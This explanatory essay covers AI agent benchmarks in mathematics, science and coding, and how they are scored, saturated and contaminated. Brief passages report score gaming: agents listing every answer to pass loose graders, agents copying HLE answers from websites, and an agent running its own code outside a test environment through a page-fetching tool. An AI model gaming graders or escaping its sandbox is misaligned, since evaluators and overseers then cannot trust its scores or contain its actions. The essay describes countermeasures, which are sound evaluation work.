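# Benchmarks for AI agents in mathematics, science, programming, data analysis and web retrieval, and what they measure together

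## How an agent is tested and scored

An AI agent is a language model that can use software tools to search the web, open files and run code, one step at a time, until it finishes a task or runs out of budget. Researchers and developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a set method for scoring each attempt. The tasks usually come from several fields: school and competition mathematics, graduate-level science, programming, data analysis, and general assistant tasks that require a web search. Papers and leaderboards often list the scores side by side or average them. A higher average is a reliable sign of improvement across all these fields only if a gain in one is evidence of a gain in the others.

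The vocabulary of agent testing is not settled. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments issued in January 2026, the US standards agency NIST asked which terms the field should standardize. A few distinctions are common to most sources, though. The model is the trained language model at a stated reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much reasoning it does before it answers. The scaffold, which many sources call a harness, is the software that supplies the model with prompts, tools and memory, and runs the loop that lets it take one action after another. An agent is a model together with its scaffold.

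A score therefore measures the model and its scaffold together. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes this point explicitly. The public *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) also lists results by pair, and each row gives the scaffold, model, accuracy and cost in dollars.

### From prompt to score

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of 466 questions for general assistants. Most require finding information and then using it, as in this invented example: "A national weather service publishes a spreadsheet of 2019 rainfall by station. What was the average annual total at the five wettest stations, in millimetres, to one decimal place?"

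The scaffold sends the model this question with a description of the available tools and the required answer format. GAIA's prompt requires the reply to end with "FINAL ANSWER" followed by a number, a few words or a comma-separated list, with no units unless the question calls for them. The model first replies with a search query. The scaffold runs the search and adds the results to the model's next input. The model picks a link and requests the file, which the scaffold downloads. The model then writes a few lines of code to sort the column and average the top five values, and the scaffold runs the code and returns, say, 2314.6. Finally, the model writes its answer.

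A run, also called a trial or rollout, is one attempt by one agent at one task. The trajectory, or transcript, is the recorded sequence of reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs. The grader is the procedure that turns the result into a score. For the rainfall question, it compares the agent's answer, 2314.6, with a stored answer and returns 1 or 0.

*AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the loop more formally. At step t, the agent collects an observation o(t) from its environment and retrieves relevant memory m(t). The model uses both to propose an action a(t), the scaffold checks that the action is valid, and a tool executes it, which changes the environment and the memory for step t+1. In the rainfall run, one observation is the page of search results, and the download that follows adds a file to the environment.

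Mistakes carry forward through this loop. If the agent downloads the 2018 spreadsheet, it will get the wrong number even if its arithmetic is correct. Results also vary between runs. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) treats success on a GAIA question as probabilistic, because agents retrieve live web results and chain several steps together. One of its test questions asks how many thousand hours the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would need to reach the Moon at his record pace, using the minimum distance given on Wikipedia. The arithmetic is easy, but a run can fail when the agent looks up the pace or the distance.

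### Two meanings of "multi-step"

GSM8K is a set of grade-school math word problems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives "multi-step mathematical reasoning" as the ability GSM8K is supposed to measure. The steps are inferences, and the model can write the whole solution in one reply, using only the information in the prompt.

In SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, the agent gets a real fault report from a Python project and must repair the code. It can't learn what the project's files contain by reasoning alone, so it has to open them, make a change, run something and look at the result. GAIA's difficulty levels are based partly on the number of such steps. Mialon and colleagues roughly define Level 1 questions as taking at most five steps and one tool, Level 2 questions as taking about five to ten steps and a combination of tools, and Level 3 questions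 as taking any number of either. The counts come from what human annotators did when they answered the questions.

A "multi-step" task may require a chain of inferences, or a chain of actions with new information arriving between them. The usual mix of benchmarks includes both kinds. There is no obvious reason to expect a model that can sustain a long derivation to also notice when it has downloaded the wrong file.

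Whether a task requires action depends partly on which agent is attempting it. GPT-4 without tools answered some GAIA questions for which the annotators had browsed the web, mostly because it had memorized the relevant facts. Conversely, a scaffold can turn a self-contained exercise into a series of actions. *AFlow* (2024), which describes an automatic search for good scaffolds, shows one for MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. That scaffold has prompts for writing a function, generating extra tests and fixing code that fails.

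### Graders

Matching the response against a stored answer is the most common scoring method. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences and found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the score, while 17.1% used a language model as a judge and 13.0% used human ratings.

GAIA's grader normalizes each answer according to its type (number, string or list), then checks for a near-exact match with the stored answer. This method is fast, cheap and easy for anyone to repeat, but it can reject answers over small differences in form. Anthropic describes a grader on another benchmark that penalized "96.12" because the stored value was "96.124991…". Looser matching can instead accept answers that should fail. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that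 if a grader only checks whether the response contains the right string, an agent can pass by listing every possible answer.

Matching an answer against a reference solution works badly for code, since many different programs do the same thing. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) therefore grades programs by running them. Its benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 hand-written problems with an average of 7.7 tests each, and a program counts as correct if it passes all the tests for its problem. The paper also found that wrong programs often scored higher than right ones on BLEU, a measure of textual overlap with a reference solution. Benchmarks of repository repair apply the same method on a larger scale. On SWE-bench Verified, a change must make the failing tests pass without breaking any that passed before. The tests that decide the score are called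 hidden tests because the agent cannot see them. A wrong program can still pass if the tests cover too few cases.

Some tasks have no single right output. If the task is to build a predictive model from scientific data, the natural score is a metric such as accuracy or error on held-out data, which the agent never had access to. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), a separate evaluation agent computes this metric with standard code, so that the agent under test cannot supply an evaluator that inflates its score. Another agent inspects each trajectory for attempts to game the score. Because a raw metric is hard to interpret alone, the researchers compare it with a reproduction of the published method and with what tuning only that method's settings would achieve.

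Grading reports and other long answers takes judgement. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI evaluators, says that a rubric sets out discrete scoring levels with explicit criteria for each, and that either a person or a language model can apply it. Model judges can handle almost any output, but their verdicts vary from one call to the next, and evaluators need to check them against human experts. More fundamentally, Mialon and colleagues object that a model judge must be stronger than the system it grades, which is impossible when that system is the best available. I find this less worrying when the judge has the correct answer, since checking an answer is often easier than finding it.

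 Mialon and colleagues make the same point about GAIA, where every question comes with one.

Most of these graders check only the end of a run. GAIA does not score the trajectory because several paths can lead to the right answer, and Anthropic likewise advises grading what the agent produced rather than the steps it took. A lucky or memorized answer therefore earns full marks. Zhu and colleagues state two conditions that a sound agent benchmark must meet. Task validity requires that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability in question. Outcome validity requires that the grader returns a pass if and only if the agent has solved the task. An agent that recalled 2314.6 from its training data would violate task validity, and a grader that rejected "2314.60" would violate outcome validity.

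### One attempt or several

Since runs vary, a score has to specify how many attempts it allows. Pass@1 is the share of tasks that an agent solves on a single attempt, and pass@k is the share that it solves at least once in k attempts. Making exactly k attempts per task and counting successes gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues instead make a larger number of attempts, n, count the c successes, and compute for each task

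pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the probability that k attempts, drawn at random from the n, are all failures. The benchmark score is the average over tasks.

Suppose an agent succeeds in c = 3 of n = 10 attempts at a task. At k = 1 the formula gives 1 − 7/10 = 0.30, the plain success rate. At k = 5, C(7, 5) = 21 of the C(10, 5) = 252 possible draws contain only failures, so pass@5 = 1 − 21/252 = 0.917. The shortcut 1 − (1 − 0.3)^5 gives only 0.832. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased. The observed success rate is right on average, but the chance of k straight failures is a convex function of it, so sampling noise inflates the estimated chance of failure on average and makes the shortcut's estimate of pass@k too low.

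Pass@k can also distinguish between agents that have the same pass@1. Suppose one agent solves every task in three of ten attempts, while another always solves the same 30% of tasks and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 0.30, but with ten attempts per task, the estimated pass@5 is 0.917 for the first agent and 0.30 for the second.

The gap can be large. Codex, the model that Chen and colleagues tested, solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. They point out that the higher figure assumes an oracle that knows the tests and picks the working program. That assumption is realistic for a programmer who has a test suite, but much less so for someone who asks an assistant a factual question and gets five different answers. *JoyAgent-JDGenie* (2025) defines the same metric for GAIA but reports average pass@1 unless it states otherwise. The 2021 estimator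 is still used for programming, for example in *CodeForge-MA* (2026).

Where users need consistency, Anthropic suggests pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time succeeds on all three of its attempts about 42% of the time.

### When a score stops being informative

A benchmark is saturated when its scores no longer separate the best systems. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) also require scores to be near the highest level observed. If the top models score close together without being near that level, they call the benchmark stagnated. They found saturation in nearly half of 60 language-model benchmarks.

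Contamination is the presence of benchmark tasks or answers in a model's training data, which can raise the model's score above what it would achieve on unseen tasks. Keeping answers private, as GAIA did for 300 of its questions, reduces the risk.

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Only 53.4% of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered any evidence for it.

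### Where the mixed set came from

Much of the mixed set of benchmarks comes from papers on agent design, particularly those that search automatically for better workflows (scaffolds with a structured sequence of model and tool calls). These papers paired two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and the harder MATH, with two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. *JudgeFlow* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) still reports results on only these four, along with an average.

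Other papers added benchmarks to the core set. *DebFlow* (2025) combines MATH, HumanEval and MBPP with two reading-comprehension benchmarks, HotpotQA and DROP, and with ALFWorld, a benchmark of embodied tasks. *A²Flow* (2025) covers eight benchmarks in five domains, including a game. Later collections also included GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and suites of data-analysis tasks. *CB-Orchestrator* (Sun, Shang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the core four and adds GAIA.

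Convenience probably explains much of this. A search over workflows needs a score for every candidate it tries, and Sun and colleagues use 500 training rounds for HumanEval and 1,200 for each of the other benchmarks. Their method requires only a reward between 0 and 1 for each pair of question and workflow, so it can use any task with an automatic grader, whatever ability the task tests. However, these papers use different metrics for different tasks, reporting a solve rate for mathematics, pass@1 for code, and F1 for HotpotQA and DROP. F1 gives partial credit for overlap with the correct answer.

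Older benchmarks have also stayed in use partly because a benchmark that is saturated for the best current models can still distinguish between scaffolds built on a weaker one. Both Ma and colleagues and Sun and colleagues run their main comparisons on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. With direct prompting, it solves about 46% of MATH in Sun and colleagues' tests, which leaves plenty of room for a better scaffold to improve the score.

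None of this establishes what an average over the set means, or whether the benchmarks measure one ability or several. Scores that rise and fall together across many models would suggest a single ability, although developers who train on every domain at once could produce the same pattern. To test whether improvement in one domain carries over to the others, someone has to change the scaffold or the training to target that domain, then measure performance in the rest.

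## Mathematics and science question benchmarks

The mathematics and science benchmarks in the mixed set consist of questions with short stored answers, and responses are scored by matching them to those answers. As models mastered each benchmark, researchers built a harder one in the same format. But the questions got harder in different ways, and a step in a school arithmetic problem has little in common with a step in a graduate chemistry problem.

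### Mathematics, from school arithmetic to research problems

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues introduced GSM8K in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). Contractors wrote about 8,500 math word problems, each taking two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and the researchers set aside roughly 1,300 for testing. Here is an invented problem of the same kind: "A bakery fills 15 trays with 24 rolls each. On Saturday it sells five-sixths of the rolls at 40 cents each, and on Sunday it sells the rest at half price. How many dollars does it take in?"

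There are 15 × 24 = 360 rolls. Saturday's sales are 360 × 5/6 = 300 rolls, which bring in 300 × $0.40 = $120. The remaining 360 − 300 = 60 rolls sell on Sunday at half price, $0.20 each, and bring in 60 × $0.20 = $12, so the total is $132. The grader checks for a final answer of 132. Every number in the solution is either given in the question or calculated from numbers that are. The difficulty is keeping track of seven small calculations and doing them in a sensible order.

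In 2021, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on similar problems solved about a third of the GSM8K test set. Leading models passed 95% in 2024, and the benchmark has not distinguished between them since. Epoch AI, a research organization that runs many of these tests, reported in its essay *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly failed one problem, an accidental trick question that people also get wrong.

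*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a benchmark of 12,500 competition problems in seven subjects, with 5,000 kept for testing. The model puts its final answer in a marked box, and the grader standardizes the notation before comparing it with the correct answer. No model tested in the paper scored above 7%. For a rough human baseline, a few people tried 20 problems each. A participant who did not like mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18. By early 2025, reasoning models were solving about 97% of a widely used 500-problem subset.

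The next step up was the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), an exam for people. Students who did well in an earlier round get three hours to solve 15 problems. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so grading is easy and a blind guess is almost never right. There are two versions of the exam each year, with 30 new problems in total. GPT-4o solved about 12% of the 2024 problems. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, solved 74% of them later in 2024, and in December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had solved all 30 of the 2025 problems without tools.

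FrontierMath consists of original, unpublished problems written by mathematicians. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1 to 3 as ranging from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. In the procedure described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the model reasons and runs Python within a limit of a million tokens (the fragments of text that it reads and writes). It then submits a Python function that returns the answer, often an integer or a symbolic expression. A correct answer scores one point and any other answer scores zero, regardless of the reasoning.

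When Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in 2024, models solved less than 2% of its problems. In spring 2026 the best score was 50%, from GPT-5.4 Pro, and the Heidelberg Laureate Forum Foundation's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* reported that Epoch's team expected saturation in a year or two. Saturation came within months, when OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 launch announcement for that model, reported a score of 97.6% on Tier 4, the hardest part. Tier 4 now has 43 problems, two of them public, so the score corresponds to 40 of the 41 private ones.

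OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to part of it, so its models may have had an unfair advantage. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems then in the tier, while the other 20 were held out. Five of the eight problems that the earlier GPT-5 Pro solved at least once were held out. It is even more reassuring that Claude Fable 5.1, from a rival company without that access, scored 87.8%.

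### Science, where the steps are specialist inferences

GPQA (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023) is a set of four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The questions are designed so that experts can answer them but clever outsiders with a search engine cannot. People who had or were pursuing PhDs in these fields wrote them. Two other experts in the same field tried each question, and the writer could revise it between the two attempts. Three skilled people from other fields then tried it with unrestricted web access, typically for half an hour.

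This invented question is easier than most of the real ones: "A chemist treats (R)-2-bromobutane with sodium azide in DMF and then with lithium aluminum hydride. What is the main product?" The options are (S)-butan-2-amine, (R)-butan-2-amine, an equal mixture of the two, and 2-butene. R and S label the two mirror-image forms of a molecule.

The solver must first recognize that azide, in this solvent, attacks the carbon atom from the side opposite the bromine, which flips the molecule into its mirror-image arrangement. Next, they must know that lithium aluminum hydride turns the azide into an amine without changing that arrangement. Finally, they must apply the naming rules to the new molecule, which gives the answer, (S)-butan-2-amine.

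This solution has three steps and the bakery's has seven, but the number of steps doesn't determine which problem is harder. The question doesn't supply any of the chemistry needed to answer it. A solver who forgets the flip will choose the R form, and one who assumes a different mechanism will choose the mixture, so the wrong options match plausible mistakes. Any adult can check the bakery solution line by line, but a non-chemist who looks up these reagents will find pages on several reactions and may not be able to tell which one applies. A model could therefore improve on GSM8K by tracking quantities more reliably without improving on GPQA, or improve on GPQA because its training data contained more chemistry.

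Most developers report scores on the Diamond subset, 198 questions that the experts answered correctly and most of the outsiders did not. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis quotes 65% accuracy for experts and 34% for outsiders in its *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, but those figures come from the larger collection. LabIndex, a site that catalogs benchmarks, gives 81.3% for experts on Diamond. This figure overstates the experts' accuracy because the questions were selected partly for having been answered correctly by experts.

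GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA in 2023. GPT-6 Astra now scores 96.3% on the benchmark's Diamond subset in Artificial Analysis's tests. *GPQA Diamond*, by the testing firm Vals AI, lists three models from three companies within a point of each other at about 95%. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because it is saturated.

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) was an attempt to build a lasting test of this kind. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released it in early 2025 and, with their contributors, described it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). It has 2,500 questions in dozens of subjects, from mathematics to the humanities, and some include images. One published example asks how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Most questions need a short written answer, and the rest are multiple-choice.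 A language model usually grades each reply by comparing it with the stored answer.

The organizers tested each proposed question on leading models, discarded it if they answered correctly, and sent the rest to expert reviewers. GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the finished set and o1 scored 8.0%. These scores are low partly because the organizers had removed questions that such models could answer. Even so, scores have risen a lot since then. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 74.2% with tools in November 2026, against 67.7% for Claude Opus 5.5.

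| Benchmark | Questions scored | Early model score | Recent high score | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | about 1,300 | about 33% (2021) | above 95% | saturated |
| MATH | 5,000 | 6.9% (2021) | about 97% (500-problem subset) | saturated |
| AIME | 30 a year | 12% (2024 problems) | 100% (2025 problems) | saturated |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 41 | 13% (GPT-5 Pro, older version) | 97.6% | saturated for the best model |
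| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 39% (2023, larger set) | 96.3% | saturated |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 2.7% (2025) | 74.2% (with tools) | not saturated |

The harder sets do not rank the models in the same order. In OpenAI's own comparison, GPT-6 Astra scores higher than Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath Tier 4 (97.6% to 87.8%) and GPQA Diamond (96.0% to 93.7%), but lower on HLE with tools (57.2% to 65.0%). Part of the HLE gap may come from the scaffolds, because each company ran its own model with its own search tools. Still, a lead in research-level mathematics evidently does not guarantee a lead on HLE's broad academic questions, even though HLE includes a lot of mathematics.

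### What tools change

HLE is useful for studying tools, since developers often run the same questions with and without them. R&D World (2026) compiled these scores from the developers' own reports:

| Model | HLE without tools | HLE with tools | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 |
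| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 |

The model with the lowest score gains the most from tools, and Mythos 5's 2.2-point lead over Mythos Preview disappears. This would be expected if search mostly supplies facts that the stronger model already had. Search changes what a question about hummingbird anatomy tests, from whether the model can recall or work out the fact to whether it can find the right source and read it correctly.

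Search also lets agents cheat, because people discuss HLE questions online. According to its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic blocks sites known to discuss HLE, has another model review every transcript, and marks an answer wrong if the agent took it from such a source. The agent can open only web addresses that have already appeared in its run, such as in search results. Anthropic added this rule after finding that a model with an unrestricted page-fetching tool could use public web services to run its own code outside the test environment. Other developers may take different precautions when they measure "with tools" scores.

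With code execution, a model can solve some problems by checking every case instead of reasoning mathematically. For example, an AIME-style question might be how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by neither 6 nor 10. Someone working by hand would find 166 multiples of 6 and 100 multiples of 10, but this counts the 33 multiples of 30 twice, so the answer is 1,000 − (166 + 100 − 33) = 767. With Python, the model can check all thousand numbers in a one-line loop and get the same answer without considering double counting. OpenAI reported that its small reasoning model o4-mini, released in April 2025, scored 92.7% on the 2025 AIME without tools and 99.5% with Python.

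Code can matter less on harder mathematics. ArXivMath consists of research-level problems drawn from the abstracts of recent papers. On its 49 problems from June 2026, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 91.33% without tools and 93.88% with them, a difference of a little over one problem. On Chartography, a test of reading specialized charts, tools that let Claude Fable 5.1 crop and process the image raised its score from 42.6% to 86.2%. Because the effect of tools varies this much, there is no standard correction that would make scores with tools comparable to scores without them.

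FrontierMath does not have separate scores with and without tools, because Python is part of its standard setup. Our World in Data (2026) notes that its scores reflect mathematical ability with computational tools rather than with pen and paper. Many HLE leaderboards left tools out, and others mixed scores on the full exam with scores on its text-only questions. Zoom created the *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* partly for these reasons.

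### Guessing, small sets and wrong answer keys

Random guessing gives an expected score of 25% on GPQA, which has four options per question. If a test-taker can answer a share k of the questions without guessing and picks at random on the rest, the expected score is s = k + (1 − k)/4, so k = (s − 0.25)/0.75. The outsiders' 34% then corresponds to a k of about 12%, and GPT-4's 39% to about 19%. A score of 96% falls by only about one point. The formula is rough, since a test-taker who can rule out two options guesses better than it assumes, but it shows that the early GPQA scores reflected less knowledge than the raw percentages suggest.

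Some weak models also score below chance on GPQA because Epoch AI gives no points for answers in the wrong format. Refusals can lower scores too. Claude Fable 5's safeguards block some biology and chemistry questions, and in Vals AI's tests a second model answered those instead. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that counting the refusals as failures cut the GPQA Diamond score from 93.18% to 55.56%. The lower score shows how Fable 5 performs without the second model, but it is a poor measure of how much science Fable 5 knows.

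With small sets, luck in the choice of questions matters too. If a model solves a share p of n independent problems, the standard error of its score is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. For 90% on the 30 AIME problems of one year, this is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 30) = √0.003 ≈ 0.055

or about 5.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method, which suits scores close to 100%) runs from about 74% to 97%. Two models that solve 27 and 29 problems are therefore hard to tell apart. For 96% on GPQA Diamond the standard error is about 1.4 points, and for 60% on HLE about 1 point.

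Averaging over repeated runs removes the part of this error that comes from variation between attempts, but not the part that comes from which 30 problems the examiners chose. A model that always solves the same 27 AIME problems and always fails the other three will score 90% on every run, but next year's exam might contain one problem of the kind it fails, or six.

Comparing two models on the same problems helps because neither gets an easier set, but a small number of problems still limits the comparison. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by four problems on FrontierMath Tier 4. If the models' results differ only on those four, one of two equally good models would win all four by chance one time in eight. OpenAI also reports each model's best score across reasoning-effort settings, and picking the best of several noisy scores raises every model's reported score slightly.

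Wrong answer keys do more damage because they penalize models that answer correctly. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath. The corrected version, released in June, fixed 135 problems and dropped 12, together 42% of the original 350, so even a perfect mathematician would have scored far below 100% on the old version. According to an October 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI in math*, less than 70% of the benchmark was within reach of the models of the time. Faulty problems could account for much of that apparent limit. The rise from 50% in spring to 97.6% in September is also hard to interpret, because both the models and the answer keys improved and the two scores cover different tiers.

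Errors can also distort individual results. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a faulty problem statement. After fixing it, Epoch retested every model that had scored above 10% on the tier, and only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved the problem. Each of the tier's 48 problems is worth about two percentage points.

LabIndex cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 8% of GPQA questions may be invalid. If so, a model that answered every valid question correctly and guessed on the rest would score about 94%, which is below the current record. Fewer questions may be invalid than Epoch estimated, or models may match the answer key on some flawed questions, either because the answers were in their training data or because they make the same mistake as the question's writer. In either case, a difference of a point or two at the top of the GPQA table is not evidence that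 one model is better at science.

### Problems without a stored answer

A fixed-answer test can only contain problems that people have already solved. In January 2026 Epoch AI released a pilot of *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a collection of problems that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. In September it added a larger set, FrontierMath Erdős, with conjectures drawn from problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. All 68 were open in August. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website about Erdős's problems, chose conjectures whose solutions would each be worth a paper in a high-level journal.

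Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests whether models can prove or disprove 68 unsolved conjectures. Because there are no known answers to check against, the model must write each proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. It gets one attempt at each conjecture, with up to $300 of computation and 72 hours of working time, and no internet access. Adamczewski and Bloom report that GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%. The same model had solved all but one of the private Tier 4 problems.

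The 3% score was achieved under a fixed budget, and AI systems have done more without one. By October 29, 17 of the 68 conjectures had solutions from all sources combined, many of them in OpenAI's October release of more than 700 proofs. GPT-6 Astra also helped improve a famous result about prime numbers. Mathematicians had known for over a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 246. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered this bound to 240, and it has since been lowered to 186 with Astra's help. In physics, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that these models solved two open problems about black holes.

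A fixed-answer test can no longer measure the progress of a model like this. A question written in 2024 about the best known bound on prime gaps would have had 246 as its stored answer, so the grader would have marked the tighter bound of 186 wrong. A correct answer also doesn't show that the model could prove it. On FrontierMath, a model can compute small cases, spot a pattern and submit the formula without proving it, whereas Lean accepts only a complete proof.

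Open problems have weaknesses as a benchmark. Once someone publishes a solution, later models may have seen it in training, so Epoch suggests comparing models only on conjectures that were still open at their training cutoffs. The set will shrink as AI solves more conjectures. Scores near zero are also coarse. GPT-6 Astra has solved two of the 68 conjectures, so one more proof would raise its score by half.

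## Programming benchmarks

As in mathematics, researchers have kept replacing outdated programming benchmarks with harder ones, but in programming the format has also changed. The first benchmarks required one short function in a single reply, while the newest give an agent a whole project or a working computer, and a run can last for hours.

### Short functions and contest problems

HumanEval, a set of 164 problems that Chen and colleagues published with their pass@k formula, gives the model the first line of a Python function and a short description of what the function should do. The model writes the rest, and the grader runs unit tests, which call the function with known inputs and compare the results with the right outputs. An invented example is a function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list. One test might check that [4, 9, 9, 2] gives 4. A program that sorts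 the list and takes the second item from the end would return 9 and fail this test, but it would pass if none of the test lists contained a repeated number.

MBPP has about a thousand exercises of similar size, each with a one-sentence description and three tests. In both MBPP and HumanEval, the prompt contains everything needed to solve the problem, as in GSM8K. Neither is still a useful test of leading models. GPT-4o solved about 90% of HumanEval in 2024, and the problems have been public for so long that any recent model has probably been trained on solutions to them.

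LiveCodeBench addresses that second weakness by collecting problems from programming contest sites such as LeetCode and Codeforces and recording when each one appeared. If a model's training data ends in March, an evaluator can test it using only problems published from April onwards. The problems are also harder than HumanEval's, since the obvious program is often too slow and the model has to find a faster algorithm. But the protection ends once newer models train on the same problems, so the benchmark needs a steady supply of new ones. By the end of 2025 the best models solved about 90% of the problems in common use, which made them hard to tell apart.

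### Repairing a real repository

SWE-bench uses faults that a project's developers had already fixed, instead of the invented exercises in earlier benchmarks. Its 2,294 tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, counts 850 from the web framework Django and 386 from the algebra library SymPy. Together these make up 54% of the tasks, so a SWE-bench score depends heavily on how well an agent handles those two codebases.

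Grading a task takes five steps:

1. The evaluator restores the repository (the project's collection of files) to a fixed commit, a saved snapshot from just before the developers fixed the fault.
2. The agent receives this code and the text of the issue, which is the report that a user filed. It does not see the developers' fix.
3. The agent edits the files. The difference between its version and the starting commit is its patch.
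4. The evaluator runs the fail-to-pass tests on the patched code. These tests fail on the original commit and pass with the developers' own fix, so they check for the requested change.
5. The evaluator runs the pass-to-pass tests, which pass both before and after the developers' fix. They check that the patch has not broken anything.

The agent solves the task only if every test in both groups passes. Suppose that a small library converts file sizes to bytes with this code:

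```python
UNITS = {"KB": 1000, "MB": 1000000, "Mb": 125000}

def parse_size(text):
    number, unit = text[:-2], text[-2:]
    return int(number) * UNITS[unit]
```

Here "MB" means megabytes and "Mb" means megabits, which are an eighth of the size. A user files an issue: "parse_size('5kb') crashes. Please accept lower-case units." The agent changes the last line to look up `UNITS[unit.upper()]`. This fixes the crash by turning "kb" into "KB", but it also turns "Mb" into "MB", so megabits are read as megabytes.

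| Test | Group | Original code | Agent's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| "5kb" gives 5,000 | fail-to-pass | crashes | passes |
| "5MB" gives 5,000,000 | pass-to-pass | passes | passes |
| "8Mb" gives 1,000,000 | pass-to-pass | passes | fails (gives 8,000,000) |

The patch does what the user asked but scores zero. A better patch would look for the exact unit first and try upper case only if that failed.

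An agent could have caught this mistake, because pass-to-pass tests usually come from the project's own test suite, which it can run. In the minimal scaffold that SWE-bench (2025) describes, the model writes a short thought and one shell command per turn. To do this task well, it would search the files for `parse_size`, reproduce the crash, make the edit, run the suite, see that the megabit test now fails and revise the patch. HumanEval requires only the edit. Working in a repository also requires searching, experimenting and reading error messages, which a model that writes excellent functions can still do badly.

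Longer tasks also make it harder to keep track of the goal. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) examined runs by Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 new features for real repositories, the model's median run took 150 steps. One task in the analysis listed 20 requirements. The model built nearly the whole feature, with working code, but put two functions outside the object that was supposed to contain them. It passed 121 of 137 tests of the new behavior. Scoring is all-or-nothing, so the run counted as a failure despite coming close. The median failed DeepSWE run was similarly close, passing 86% of these tests, and 84% of failed runs broke no existing behavior. Regressions like the megabit one also happen (in another case the model removed layout shifts from a website partly by deleting two components),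 but forgotten requirements seem to hurt this model's results more.

SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that human reviewers checked, and for two years it was the standard score reported for coding models. It is now of little use for comparing the best models. Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency, lists Claude Fable 5 at 95.0% in June 2026 and attributes the same figure to Vals AI's tests. OpenAI's audit also found that many of the tests it examined reject correct solutions.

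SWE-Bench Pro uses the same grading method but has harder tasks. Its public part has 731 tasks from 11 repositories, which require changes to several files. In 2026, Mehta and colleagues measured a score of 60.1% for Kimi K2.7 Code with mini-swe-agent, the minimal scaffold described above. Kimi K2.7 Code is a middling model by current standards, so there is probably less room for improvement on SWE-Bench Pro than this score implies.

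### Long jobs in a terminal

Terminal-Bench (2025) covers any job that a person can do by typing commands. At launch, it had 80 tasks, each with its own container (an isolated computer environment), a human-verified solution, and tests that check the state of the container after the agent finishes. The tasks ranged from configuring networks to analyzing data and fixing security holes. Tasks don't have to involve a reported issue or an existing project.

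One current task is to write a faster replacement for part of NetworkX, a Python library for analyzing networks. The agent's version must give the same answers as the original on awkward inputs, including empty networks, and run at least 5,000 times faster on a hidden set of 300-node networks. The agent can't tell from a single function call whether an approach will work, so it has to build a version, time it and try again.

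The benchmark has changed quickly:

| Version | Released | Tasks | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | harder tasks with better checks |
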